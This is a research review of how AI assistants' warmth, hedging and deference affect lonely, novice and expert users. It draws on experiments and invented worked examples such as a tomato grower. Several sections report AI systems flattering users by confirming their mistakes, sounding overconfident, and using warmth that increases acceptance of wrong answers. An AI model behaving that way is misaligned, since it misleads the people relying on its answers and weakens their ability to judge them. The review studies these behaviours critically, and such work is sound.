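In a trial of warmth, it is better to risk priming participants by asking the questions before the treatment than to ask them afterwards, because warmth is likely to change how people feel about the assistant and perhaps about themselves. Researchers can weaken priming by sending the questionnaire about a week ahead, mixed with unrelated questions. If they are still worried, they can use what Blackwell and colleagues call randomised placement, which randomly assigns each participant to answer the questions before or after the treatment. A gap between the two groups' average treatment effects would be a sign of priming.

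### Cut-offs, passing states and combinations

Studies that use the 3-question UCLA scale set different cutoffs for loneliness. *Clinical relevance of loneliness in the treatment of depression* notes that most studies count people as lonely if they score either above 4 or above 6, while *Oral health-related quality of life and loneliness among older adults* uses a cutoff of 6 or more. Someone who scores 5 is therefore lonely only in studies that use the "above 4" cutoff.

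A cut-off also throws information away. Suppose the researchers in the invented trial had called users lonely at 6 or more, and that lonely users averaged 8 points and the others 4 (again, invented figures). The effects of −7 and +3 could then come from a straight line,

τ(s) = 13 − 2.5s,

where s is the loneliness score. On this line, warmth gains the least lonely users 5.5 points, costs users who score 6 only 2 points, and costs those who score 9 as much as 9.5. But the same two averages could also come from a sudden step, with every lonely user losing 7. A developer deciding whom to protect would want to know which it was, and only an analysis of the full score can show it. That analysis should allow for curves, since a straight line would hide a harm confined to the loneliest people. Loneliness scores also tend to bunch at the low end, so a trial that recruits from the general public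 may have few people at 8 or 9. A cut-off chosen in advance is still useful for reporting results and for decisions that have to be yes or no.

Some scores describe a lasting trait and others a passing state. PHQ-9 and WHO-5 cover the past two weeks. The UCLA loneliness questions have no fixed period, but people's answers still shift. *Beyond contextual stressors* cites a correlation of 0.73 between people's scores on the 20-question version at two sittings. Someone who scores as lonely in the week after a break-up may not be lonely by the end of a month-long trial. If the outcome is wellbeing after a month, averaging two measurements from before the trial gives a steadier picture than using one. If the outcome is whether a user accepts advice in a particular conversation, researchers need to know how the user felt just before it. They can't treat a mood score from the middle of the trial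 as a starting measurement, because the assistant may already have affected it.

People also belong to several groups at once. A nurse asking about her own chest pain is both an expert and in distress, and a hedged answer that suits her at work may frighten her now. Separate averages for experts and for distressed users would not show this. The combined risk level that Chu and colleagues used would also hide any effect that differed between lonely and anxious people. Studying combinations of characteristics requires a large sample, though. If 20% of users are lonely, 10% are experts and the two are unrelated, a trial of 1,000 people comparing two assistants will contain about 20 lonely experts, or 10 for each assistant. It therefore makes sense to name one or two combinations in advance and recruit for them.

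### Finding groups by clustering

Researchers can use an algorithm to group people with similar scores across many measures, instead of choosing the groups themselves. *Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) did this with a survey of 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. Respondents filled in the 8-question UCLA scale, the 6-question Lubben scale and many others covering personality, self-esteem, attitudes and problematic chatbot use.

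The researchers reduced the measures to ten composite variables and applied k-means clustering. This method starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each person to the nearest, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. They chose seven clusters:

| Profile | Share | Chatbot use | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged light users | 7.7% | Minimal | Average |
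| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23.0% | Average | Low |
| AI-wary light users | 11.9% | Average to low | Low |
| Lonely moderate users | 13.6% | Average | High |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18.3% | High | Below average |
| Lonely light users | 14.6% | Average | High |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 10.9% | Average frequency, short sessions | High |

Liu and colleagues put the most emphasis on the contrast between fulfilled dependent users and lonely moderate ones. Both groups scored high on problematic use, but only the second was lonely.

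The profiles are less distinct than their names suggest. K-means always returns the number of groups it is set to find, even if people vary smoothly. A common check is the silhouette score, (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is a person's average distance from the other members of their own cluster and b is their average distance from members of the nearest other cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1 and averaged −0.04 here, so respondents were typically no closer to their own cluster than to a neighbouring one. The researchers describe this as some overlap. They also point to significant differences between clusters in loneliness and use, but grouping people by such measures almost always produces differences in them.

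A statistical model based on the survey data explains about half of the variation in loneliness (R² = 0.496), but chatbot use contributes little to that. The strongest predictors were neuroticism (β = 0.358) and the size of a person's social network (β = −0.316), followed by problematic chatbot use (β = 0.166) and agreeableness (β = −0.147). Session length was not a significant predictor (β = 0.060, p = 0.126). Longer sessions were associated with slightly more loneliness among people who felt more drawn to someone close to them, but this moderating effect only just reached significance (p = 0.049). Because the model was exploratory and had many candidate variables, that result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

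A survey taken at one moment can't establish effects, although the conference version of the paper is titled *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (2025). Lonely people may seek out chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or a third factor such as a bereavement may cause both loneliness and chatbot use. Respondents chose their own products, mainly Snapchat's My AI, Character.ai and Replika, so chatbot warmth was not randomised. The sample did not include people who had stopped using companions, perhaps because the companions had harmed them. Loneliness also helped to define the user profiles, so differences in loneliness between profiles are not evidence that similar use led to different outcomes.

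Clusters can still be useful in an experiment. Researchers would compute them from scores collected before the trial, fix the rule for assigning people to them, and then compare the warm and neutral styles within each cluster. They should also check that the clusters reappear in a second sample.

### Inferring groups from chat logs

Companies have far more chat logs than questionnaires, and Liu and colleagues recommend tools that identify users with risky patterns of use. A classifier could label users as lonely from what they write, but its mistakes would make the differences between lonely users and others look smaller than they are.

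Suppose, in the invented trial, that a classifier flags 80% of lonely users and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 users it flags 160 lonely people and 80 others. If its errors are unrelated to how people respond to warmth, the average effect among flagged users is

(160 × (−7) + 80 × 3) / 240 = −3.7,

about half of the true −7. Among the rest it is +2.5. A weaker classifier, which caught half of the lonely users and wrongly flagged 20% of the others, would report −0.8 for the flagged group, and the harm would be easy to miss.

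A user's messages are partly replies to the assistant, and people may disclose more loneliness to a warm assistant. Labelling users by their messages during the trial would therefore recreate the problem of the waverers. Using logs from before the trial or each user's first message avoids this, though one message may reveal very little.

Such a label is also a guess about someone's mental health, which they may not have chosen to disclose. Permission to store conversations for improving a product doesn't obviously cover making that guess, and a wrong label can do harm if other people see it or if it changes how the product responds to the user. Researchers who use these labels should ask for consent to the inference itself, store the labels separately from account details, and delete them once they have the group results. They will need questionnaire scores from some of the users anyway,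 to find out how often the classifier is wrong. In a trial, giving everyone the three UCLA questions before they start is usually simpler.

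## How novices and experts read confident and hedged answers

A gardener who knows tomatoes can check an assistant's advice against her own experience, but a novice may have to judge it by how certain it sounds. Confident wording could therefore mislead novices without affecting experts, and hedging could protect novices but irritate experts. Experiments support parts of this theory, though they also show experts following bad advice in their own field.

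### How tone and knowledge combine

Users come to an answer with a general opinion of how often the assistant is right. They adjust that opinion for how certain the answer sounds and for how well its content fits what they know. If they are still in doubt and know where to look, they may check. Then they accept the answer or reject it. Bayes' rule gives an idealised version of the adjustment:

odds that the answer is right = O × T × K.

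O is the user's odds that the answer is right, before reading it. T (tone) is the probability that the assistant sounds like this when it is right, divided by the probability that it sounds like this when it is wrong. K (knowledge) is the same ratio for the content, judged by what the user knows. For a complete novice, K is 1 because right and wrong answers look equally plausible. Multiplying T and K assumes that tone and content are independent evidence.

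In an invented example, unrelated to the warmth trial, a novice and an expert ask the same two questions about tomatoes. The assistant correctly attributes yellow lower leaves to too much water. It wrongly attributes dark, sunken patches on the fruit to a fungus and recommends a spray. The patches are blossom end rot, which comes from uneven watering and a lack of calcium. Both users expect the assistant to be right four times out of five, so O is 4. A confident tone doesn't change their odds, but a hedge makes them divide the odds by 4. The expert's knowledge multiplies the odds by 10 for the right answer and divides them by 20 for the wrong one.

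| Invented data: belief that the answer is right | Confident wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| Novice, right answer | 80% | 50% |
| Novice, wrong answer | 80% | 50% |
| Expert, right answer | 98% | 91% |
| Expert, wrong answer | 17% | 5% |

If the novice and the expert both follow advice only when they think it is at least 70% likely to be right, the hedge changes both of the novice's decisions and neither of the expert's. It keeps the novice from buying a useless spray, which reduces overreliance, but it also keeps him from following the correct advice to water less, which causes underreliance. An expert who knew nothing about fruit disorders would have a K of 1 for that question and would make the same decisions as the novice.

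Several experiments have tested how tone affects laypeople, but the claim that it sways novices more than experts is closer to conjecture. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, say only that non-experts "might be" especially susceptible to superficial features such as an answer's length or lack of hedging. They infer this from research showing that people who don't know a topic are worse at judging other people's expertise in it.

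Novices could also trust the assistant less from the start, which would lower O. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. One participant relied on ChatGPT for everyday questions but would never trust it on important, complex questions in areas they knew nothing about. This is only one person's account, but it shows that people who lack knowledge aren't necessarily credulous. The idea that experts resent needless hedging is also conjecture.

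### Hedges that track the chance of error

In the tomato example the assistant hedged both answers, so the hedge couldn't help the novice tell them apart. Suppose instead that it answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and hedges 25 of its answers. The novice accepts every confident answer and rejects every hedged one.

| Invented data | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|
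| 25 hedges placed at random | 20 | 5 |
| 25 hedges placed mostly on errors | 9 | 16 |

With random hedges, T is 1 and a well-informed user would ignore them. With the better-placed ones, T is (9/80) ÷ (16/20), or 0.14, so a hedge should make the user divide the odds by about 7. The wording and number of hedges are the same in both cases, so the difference in usefulness comes only from their placement.

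Steyvers and Peters distinguish two properties that a confidence signal needs, calibration and sensitivity. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into groups with similar stated confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |confₘ − accₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m, N is the total, and confₘ and accₘ are the group's average confidence and its accuracy. Lower is better. Sensitivity means that right answers get more confidence than wrong ones. Its measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An assistant that called every answer "80% likely" and was right 80% of the time would have an ECE of zero and an AUC of 0.5. Its users would know how much to trust it overall but not when.

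Models' hedges often score poorly on both ECE and AUC. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected human ratings of how confident thousands of phrases sound, trained a small model to predict those ratings, and used it to score the hedges in answers to factual questions. On a hard set of questions, where GPT-5-mini was right only about 20% of the time, the ECE of its wording was 0.48. Instructing it to hedge when uncertain lowered this to 0.34. On an easier set, the same instruction raised the AUC only from 0.54 to 0.60. GPT-5-mini is no longer a current model, but in more recent preregistered tests, Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, also found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, though they were underconfident on the easiest ones. If experts ask harder questions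 than novices do, they may receive the most overconfident answers.

Some hedging has little to do with how much the speaker knows. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), models that played a citizen addressing a monarch almost always expressed uncertainty. People also hedge out of politeness, and a reader can't easily tell a polite hedge from a warning that the answer may be wrong.

### Experiments with laypeople

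One of the first large experiments on hedging by language models came from Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*. In September 2023, 404 online workers each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople wouldn't know. A fictional AI search engine gave the right answer to four and the wrong answer to the other four. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four conditions:

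- the AI never hedged
- the AI hedged half of its answers in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...")
- the AI hedged half of its answers impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems...")
- no AI

Everyone was free to search the web.

First-person hedging lowered participants' agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the accuracy of their final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Accuracy was 67.9% with impersonal hedging, which didn't differ significantly from the unhedged condition. People without AI did at least as well as everyone else, at 74.2%.

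This looks like a clear success for first-person hedges, but the researchers had placed the hedges at random. A hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. Participants gained because the AI was no better than a coin toss and the hedges made them trust it less. An exploratory analysis of the two hedging conditions shows what this cost them:

| Participants' accuracy | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
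|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person condition | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal condition | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

An impersonal hedge led to a loss of 11.7 points when the AI was right and a gain of 15.2 points when it was wrong. If users reacted the same way to a better assistant, randomly placed impersonal hedges would do more harm than good once the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the threshold would be about 74%. These figures are rough because the underlying estimates are uncertain and people who found an assistant reliable might learn to ignore its hedges. Still, a developer can't assume that hedging would produce the same 9-point gain in an assistant that is usually right.

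Kim and colleagues also found some evidence for the checking step. In the first-person condition, participants reported searching the web for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. The planned analyses compared wordings, not users with different levels of medical knowledge, so the experiment shows how novices react but not whether experts react differently.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can tell from a model's explanation whether its answer is right. Their 301 participants each saw answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. They used AUC to measure how well each separated right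 answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 being chance. For GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o-mini, internal confidence had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while the estimates of people who read the models' normal explanations had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence therefore held useful information about likely errors, most of which was missing from their explanations.

A second set of experiments used explanations of three different lengths that described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

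Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's calibration and sensitivity both improved. This simulates a well-calibrated assistant using existing data, so it's weaker evidence than testing one in a new experiment.

Even in this subset, participants' own answers to the exam questions didn't become more accurate. Across the exam experiments, when people rejected the model's choice, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell when to doubt the model but couldn't give more accurate answers themselves. Kim and colleagues' participants did improve, probably because a yes-or-no question leaves only one alternative and they could look things up. A novice who can't check an answer may learn little from even a well-placed hedge, except when to ask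 someone else.

Steyvers and colleagues also compared people who rated their knowledge of a topic above and below 50%. With GPT-3.5, the two groups' AUCs were 0.600 and 0.579, with no evidence of a real difference, and the results for PaLM 2 were similar. This comparison tests whether expertise helps people judge a model's answers, but not whether it changes how they respond to hedging. It is also a weak test of expertise, because participants rated themselves after seeing the model's answers and few were specialists.

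### Experiments with professionals

The most direct comparison of novices with experts comes from medicine. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a study in which laypeople and physicians made diagnoses with AI advice. The AI's explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale. This fits the theory that knowledge protects against fluent mistakes, but the result concerns the effect of explanations, not of confident or hedged wording.

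Other physicians were less resistant. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 736 answers that physicians gave first without a language model and then with one. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%) and gave it up for bad advice in the remaining third or so of cases. When the physician had been wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time, so underreliance was also common.

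The two results may conflict less than they seem to. A physician's K in the formula varies from case to case. Some of the physicians who started with the right answer were probably unsure of it, which made them close to novices on those cases. A trial that labels people "expert" by profession will miss this variation, which is another reason to test knowledge of the specific questions. Comparing aided and unaided answers also can't show how much the model's tone contributed.

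In a well-known case from 2023, a lawyer made the same kind of mistake when he included judicial opinions invented by ChatGPT in a brief. He presumably knew how to look up a case but did not check these.

Experts can also distrust correct answers, and how often they do so seems to depend on the system. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared an agentic version of OpenAI's o3 model with a non-agentic one. Physicians trusted wrong outputs at similar rates for both, 23.9% and 27.4%. They distrusted correct outputs at a rate of 4.6% for the agentic version and 52.9% for the non-agentic one. The study compared systems, so the wording of the answers is only one possible explanation for the gap.

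*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined AI advice in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. Participants who reported more professional experience relied less on the AI and, according to the study, may have underused good advice as a result. Time pressure increased reliance, so experts may rely on AI more in a busy clinic than in a quiet experiment. The comparison between levels of expertise didn't involve hedging.

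*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) comes closest to testing whether an uncertainty signal works differently for different users. Its AI sometimes withheld its prediction, which is close to the strongest possible hedge. The study compared 78 clinicians who had used clinical decision-support tools before with 181 who had not. Showing AI predictions lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points among the experienced users and by 12 among the others. When the AI could abstain, the experienced users recovered all 9 points, but the others recovered only 3.

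This large gap runs against the idea that signals of uncertainty mainly help inexperienced people. However, the groups differ in experience with AI tools, not in medical knowledge. The researchers also analysed each group separately, and separate estimates alone don't establish that the effects differ.

A direct test of the theory would measure domain knowledge before the trial, then randomise hedged and confident wording separately for right and wrong answers. If the theory is correct, hedging should reduce novices' acceptance of both kinds of answer and have much less effect on experts. Averaging over right and wrong answers would hide this effect, because novices' gains from rejecting more wrong answers would offset their losses from rejecting more right ones.

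### Comparing kinds of hedge

Hedging involves several choices, including how strongly to express doubt, whose perspective to express it from, and how much of the text it applies to (*U-Lens*, 2026).

Small changes in how confident an answer sounds can greatly change how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested this with trivia answers that began with particular phrases. People relied on 4% of answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% beginning "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% beginning "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% beginning "I am certain it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests few judgements per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" may therefore be partly chance, but the gap between 4% and 96% is too large to explain that way.

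Xu, Song and Lee found that medium uncertainty did better than high or low uncertainty on every measure, regardless of the AI's accuracy. This is a reason to be careful with user ratings. If people prefer moderately hedged answers whether or not the assistant is usually right, a developer who follows their preferences will end up with an assistant that hedges every answer moderately, and users won't be able to tell from the hedges which answers are more likely to be right.

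The experiment by Kim and colleagues is the best comparison of first-person and impersonal hedges. First-person hedges improved overall accuracy more, but the difference between hedged and unhedged answers was larger with impersonal hedges. One explanation is that first-person hedges made people suspicious of the whole system. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person condition answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal condition and 33.0% among people who never saw a hedge.

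Participants' explanations fit this reading. In the first-person condition, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal condition, where more people blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. First-person hedges also reduced people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while impersonal ones did not. The participants were laypeople, so experts are not the only people hedging irritates. They were all English readers in the US, and readers of other languages may weigh such phrases differently.

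Numbers express confidence more precisely than words. Microsoft's design guidance cites Kim and colleagues on first-person hedges and gives "I am 60% confident that…" as an example, although their experiment tested only verbal phrases. The guidance warns developers that such measures can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

Tao and colleagues compared how well numerical confidence and verbal hedges signal whether an answer is right, but did not test how users respond to them. On two sets of factual questions, GPT-5-mini's numerical confidence separated right from wrong answers better than its hedges did (AUCs of 0.74 and 0.79, against 0.60 and 0.67). But the numbers were further from the model's actual accuracy than the hedges were (expected calibration errors of 0.32 and 0.33, against 0.21 and 0.23). An expert who uses the assistant often might learn to correct for inflated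 percentages, while a novice is more likely to take "90%" literally.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested something close to marking only the doubtful claims in an answer, which is meant to show users what to check. The large experiment displayed uncertainty for individual tokens (words or parts of words), for the relations stated in an answer, or for the answer as a whole. Token-level marking increased agreement with the AI, and the study concludes that such detailed cues can increase acceptance without improving people's ability to detect errors. Marking relations made people less likely to click on links or search the web. Perhaps users took the unmarked parts as verified, or felt that the AI had already done the checking. Either would be risky for novices in particular, because they are unlikely to catch an error that the assistant fails to mark.

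## How warmth and deference affect users with less knowledge

Warmth and deference, like confident wording, could mislead a novice. A friendly tone may make a wrong answer easier to accept, and a deferential assistant may confirm a mistake the user has already made. For example, if a gardener who is overwatering her tomatoes suggests more water and the assistant agrees, the problem will get worse. Someone who knows plants should be harder to mislead in either way, but the most detailed experiments on warmth and deference provide much more evidence about novices than about experts.

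### Warmth and wrong answers

Yazan and colleagues tested the effect of a chatbot's warmth using factual questions that few people can answer from memory. Each of the 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A warm or neutral chatbot based on GPT-4.1 displayed its answer next to each question. Three of its six answers were wrong, including a mosquito instead of a tigress for the man-eating animal. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or use other AI tools, while a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. The warm answers were rewrites of the neutral ones, so the experiment doesn't measure whether warmth makes the model itself less accurate.

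The results are in log-odds, where 0 means no effect. The literacy column shows the difference associated with one standard deviation more chatbot literacy.

| Outcome | Warm chatbot | Chatbot literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | 0.72 (p = .030) | −0.15 (p = .372) |
| Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 (p = .347) | 0.41 (p = .012) |
| Agreeing with a right answer | 0.66 (p = .057) | −0.15 (p = .402) |

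An effect of 0.72 roughly doubles the odds that a user accepts a wrong answer. Someone who would accept a neutral chatbot's wrong answer half the time would accept a warm one's about 67% of the time.

Warmth raised agreement with the chatbot's wrong answers without significantly lowering accuracy, perhaps partly because it moved people from one wrong answer to another. Each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose a different wrong one. The accuracy estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 0.3, so a large loss in accuracy remains possible.

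Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth had a significant effect on agreement only when the chatbot was wrong. However, the estimated effect when the chatbot was right was nearly as large and was just short of statistical significance. The simplest reading is that warmth made people agree more in general.

Access to the web didn't prevent overreliance. Checking was mostly a personal habit, with 82 people opening ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never doing so. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked, and those who opened more ordinary pages were no more accurate. The participants may be unusual, though, because most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension.

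### What the literacy result does not show

If warmth makes people accept mistakes and literacy helps them find the right answer, it is tempting to conclude that warmth does most harm to less literate users. The study can't show this, because its models have no term combining warmth with literacy. The one for agreement with wrong answers has the form

log-odds of agreeing = b + 0.72W − 0.15L + other terms,

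where W is 1 for the warm chatbot and 0 for the neutral one, and L is literacy. Warmth adds 0.72 whatever the value of L. If the model had an extra term, c × W × L, a negative c would mean that warmth had less influence on more literate users.

Converting the results to percentages can make them appear to show such a difference. Adding 0.72 to the log-odds raises a 20% chance of agreeing to 34%, a 50% chance to 67% and an 80% chance to 89%. These gains of 14, 17 and 9 points differ because of the shape of the logistic curve, so they aren't evidence that users respond differently.

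Participants rated their own literacy, by reporting how familiar they were with seven terms, including "token" and "hallucination", instead of taking a test. They gave these ratings after the task, when doubts about the chatbot's answers could have changed them. Reanalysing the existing data with the missing statistical term would be an easy first check, but a convincing test would measure literacy before the task.

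The study also provides little evidence about domain experts. Average familiarity with the topics was between 1.7 and 2.3 on a seven-point scale, so nearly everyone was a novice. People who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it (0.42, p = .008). But participants rated their familiarity after reading the chatbot's answer, and a fluent explanation may have made the topic feel familiar, so this result doesn't show that knowledge makes people more likely to accept wrong answers.

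### Deference and mistakes novices already hold

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied deference in a longer task. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two programs, each with four planted errors. One program predicted people's incomes and the other predicted the quality of wine. Every student used a deferential assistant for one program and a less deferential one for the other, with the order balanced across students.

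Both assistants ran on GPT-4.1. Before either replied, another model compared the student's message with the solutions and listed any misconceptions. Both assistants received this list, but the deferential one also had instructions to support the student's beliefs, while the other tended to correct the mistakes. An ordinary assistant wouldn't have such a list, so the contrast is probably larger than it would be between two real products. The researchers also encouraged students to ask about their own hypotheses, which gave the deferential assistant more mistakes to agree with.

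The deferential assistant also gave worse advice when a student was mistaken. On test questions containing misconceptions, an automated judge rated it the more accurate of the two 23% of the time and the other assistant 68% of the time. The experiment therefore measures the effect of deference together with the bad advice it produces, rather than the effect of an agreeable manner alone. Sycophancy does damage in practice through this same combination.

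With the deferential assistant, students achieved on average 5% of the possible improvement in their program's score, which was not distinguishable from no improvement, compared with 49% with the less deferential assistant.

Bo and colleagues measured students' beliefs by having them rate 12 statements about each program, before and after using the assistant, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). They reversed the ratings of false statements so that a positive score always meant a correct belief. The less deferential assistant significantly improved scores on beliefs that had started out wrong, while the deferential one did not. The number of correct beliefs didn't differ significantly between the assistants, so the difference was mainly in how confident students were. These results fit the claim that the deferential assistant failed to correct misconceptions better than they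 fit Bo and colleagues' stronger claim that sycophancy can reinforce them.

One result offers weak evidence that experience with AI may protect people. In the statistical model, the deferential assistant lowered belief scores by 21.6 points, but an interaction term reduced that drop by 17.2 points for students who often used language models. The model has no separate term for frequent use, so if frequent users had more accurate beliefs whichever assistant they used, the interaction term would include some of that advantage. The sample is also small for this comparison, with only 24 students, 15 of whom used chatbots daily.

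Students followed both assistants' advice about equally often, but spent more of their time overrelying on the deferential one. The overreliance finding adds less evidence than the performance and belief scores do, because the researchers defined overreliance partly by whether the assistant had confirmed a student's mistake, and they had designed the deferential assistant to confirm mistakes.

Most students didn't notice the deference. When asked to compare the assistants, 12 saw no difference, 5 mentioned things like formatting or depth of explanation, and only 7 described anything like sycophancy. Some thought they had got worse help because they had asked worse questions. Students spent only about 15 minutes with each assistant, so people might notice more over time. Ratings of helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment didn't differ significantly, but students thought their program had improved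 more with the less deferential assistant.

A study of novices alone cannot show that deference harms them more than it harms experts. Experts might do just as badly when they are wrong, or they might do better for reasons other than resisting flattery. As a hypothetical example, suppose a deferential assistant fails to correct half the mistakes that a franker one would fix, whoever the user is. A novice who starts with six mistakes keeps three and an expert who starts with two keeps one, so deference harms the novice more even though both are equally susceptible to it.

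A developer choosing one style for all users cares about total harm, so its trial should give experts and novices the same ordinary tasks. Researchers testing whether expertise helps people resist an assistant's deference should instead use problems on which both groups initially make similar numbers of mistakes.

### Warmth when nobody knows the subject

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) used an invented subject so that no participant would know more about it than another. The 407 UK participants read about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts had identified risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant that argued the experts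 had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

The researchers gave everyone the same arguments but independently varied the assistant's tone and the type of explanation. The tone was either neutral or warm, with greetings, praise and emojis. The explanations were either general or contextualised, meaning that they used analogies and terms from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

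The persuasion score is a person's confidence in the experts before the conversation minus their confidence afterwards, so a fall from 70 to 60 gives a score of +10. A higher score means that the assistant was more persuasive, and a negative effect of warmth means that people kept more of their confidence in the experts when the assistant was warmer.

| Loss of confidence in the experts, adjusted means | Neutral tone | Warm tone | Effect of warmth |
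|---|---|---|---|
| General explanations | 11.75 | 4.04 | −7.71 (p = .022) |
| Contextualised explanations | 4.16 | 8.15 | +3.99 (p = .235) |

Averaged over both kinds of explanation, the effect of warmth was −1.86 points, which was not significant (p = .431). Warmth made the assistant clearly less persuasive when explanations were general. The 3.99-point increase with tailored explanations could easily be chance, so the study doesn't establish that tailoring reverses the effect. But the two effects in the last column differed significantly from each other (p = .014), so a test of warmth on an assistant without personal information may not apply to one that tailors its explanations to the user.

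These changes in confidence did not carry over into decisions. Of the people who first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after the conversation, and neither warmth nor contextualisation detectably changed that share. We can't call this overreliance, because the scenario had no correct answer. Every participant talked to an assistant, so we also don't know how many would have changed their minds without one.

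Warmth increased agreement in the quiz but reduced persuasion here, although both chatbots used a similar style, with praise and emojis. In the quiz, participants were looking for a correct answer among conflicting sources, while in the flood scenario the assistant was arguing against experts. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade in the flood scenario, but they did not test this. The warm replies were also easier to read, and the effect of warmth alone was no longer significant after adjusting for readability. That adjustment can't settle why warmth reduced persuasion, because readability was one of the things the warm style changed.

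The flood experiment used the same seven-term literacy scale as the quiz and also didn't test literacy as a moderator. People who rated themselves more literate were more likely to side with the assistant by rejecting the budget (standardised coefficient 0.176, p = .008). Together with the quiz result, this suggests that self-rated AI literacy is not a general protection against being influenced.

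### Studies that include experts

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) compared how people with more and less investment expertise responded to advice from an AI. Those with less expertise moved further towards the AI's advice on every behavioural measure and felt more influenced by it. Those with more expertise rated the AI higher on moral trust (a standardised difference of 0.41) but followed it less. Researchers using that trust rating to identify the people most open to influence would therefore have picked the wrong group.

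The experiment also varied whether the AI personalised its style, but the comparison by expertise combines all the versions. It shows that novices moved more towards the advice overall, but not that style affected them more. Testing that would require estimating the effect of style separately in each group and comparing the estimates. The result would be imprecise, because only 36 higher-expertise participants used versions without a personalised style and 52 used versions with one. Moving towards the advice isn't necessarily a mistake, since people who know little about investing often have good reason to listen.

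### Do experts want bluntness and novices encouragement?

A common intuition is that experts want blunt answers while novices need encouragement. This runs together what people like, what they learn and how well they perform. It also treats encouragement and correction as opposites, although an assistant can combine them in any way, as these invented replies to the tomato grower show:

| | Corrects her | Defers to her |
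|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | "It's good that you're keeping an eye on them. They're getting too much water, though, so let the soil dry out." | "You clearly know your plants. Yes, give them more water." |
| Blunt | "No. You're overwatering them." | "Yes. Water them more." |

The novices in Bo and colleagues' study disagreed about what tone they preferred. Two said that a friendly tone encouraged them or made it easier to ask questions. Others had come to associate a cheerful, agreeable tone with unreliable answers, and one would "rather have the chatbot be rude". These are interview remarks from a handful of students, but they show that novices don't all want the same tone.

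Participants in *ExPerT* (2026) rated answers without knowing how the system had produced them, and were generally more satisfied when it had taken their expertise into account. An expert may prefer such an answer because it skips what they already know. That preference is about content and doesn't show that experts want a blunter tone.

The best evidence on learning here is the change in students' beliefs, and that change favoured correction. Students didn't rate the two assistants significantly differently for how much they had learned, so self-reports alone would have missed this. This is a reason for caution about *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026), which tested a product adviser that adapted to novices and experts but measured learning by self-report. A quiz straight after the task is better than a self-report, but it doesn't measure what students will remember a week later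 or whether they can repair the next program alone.

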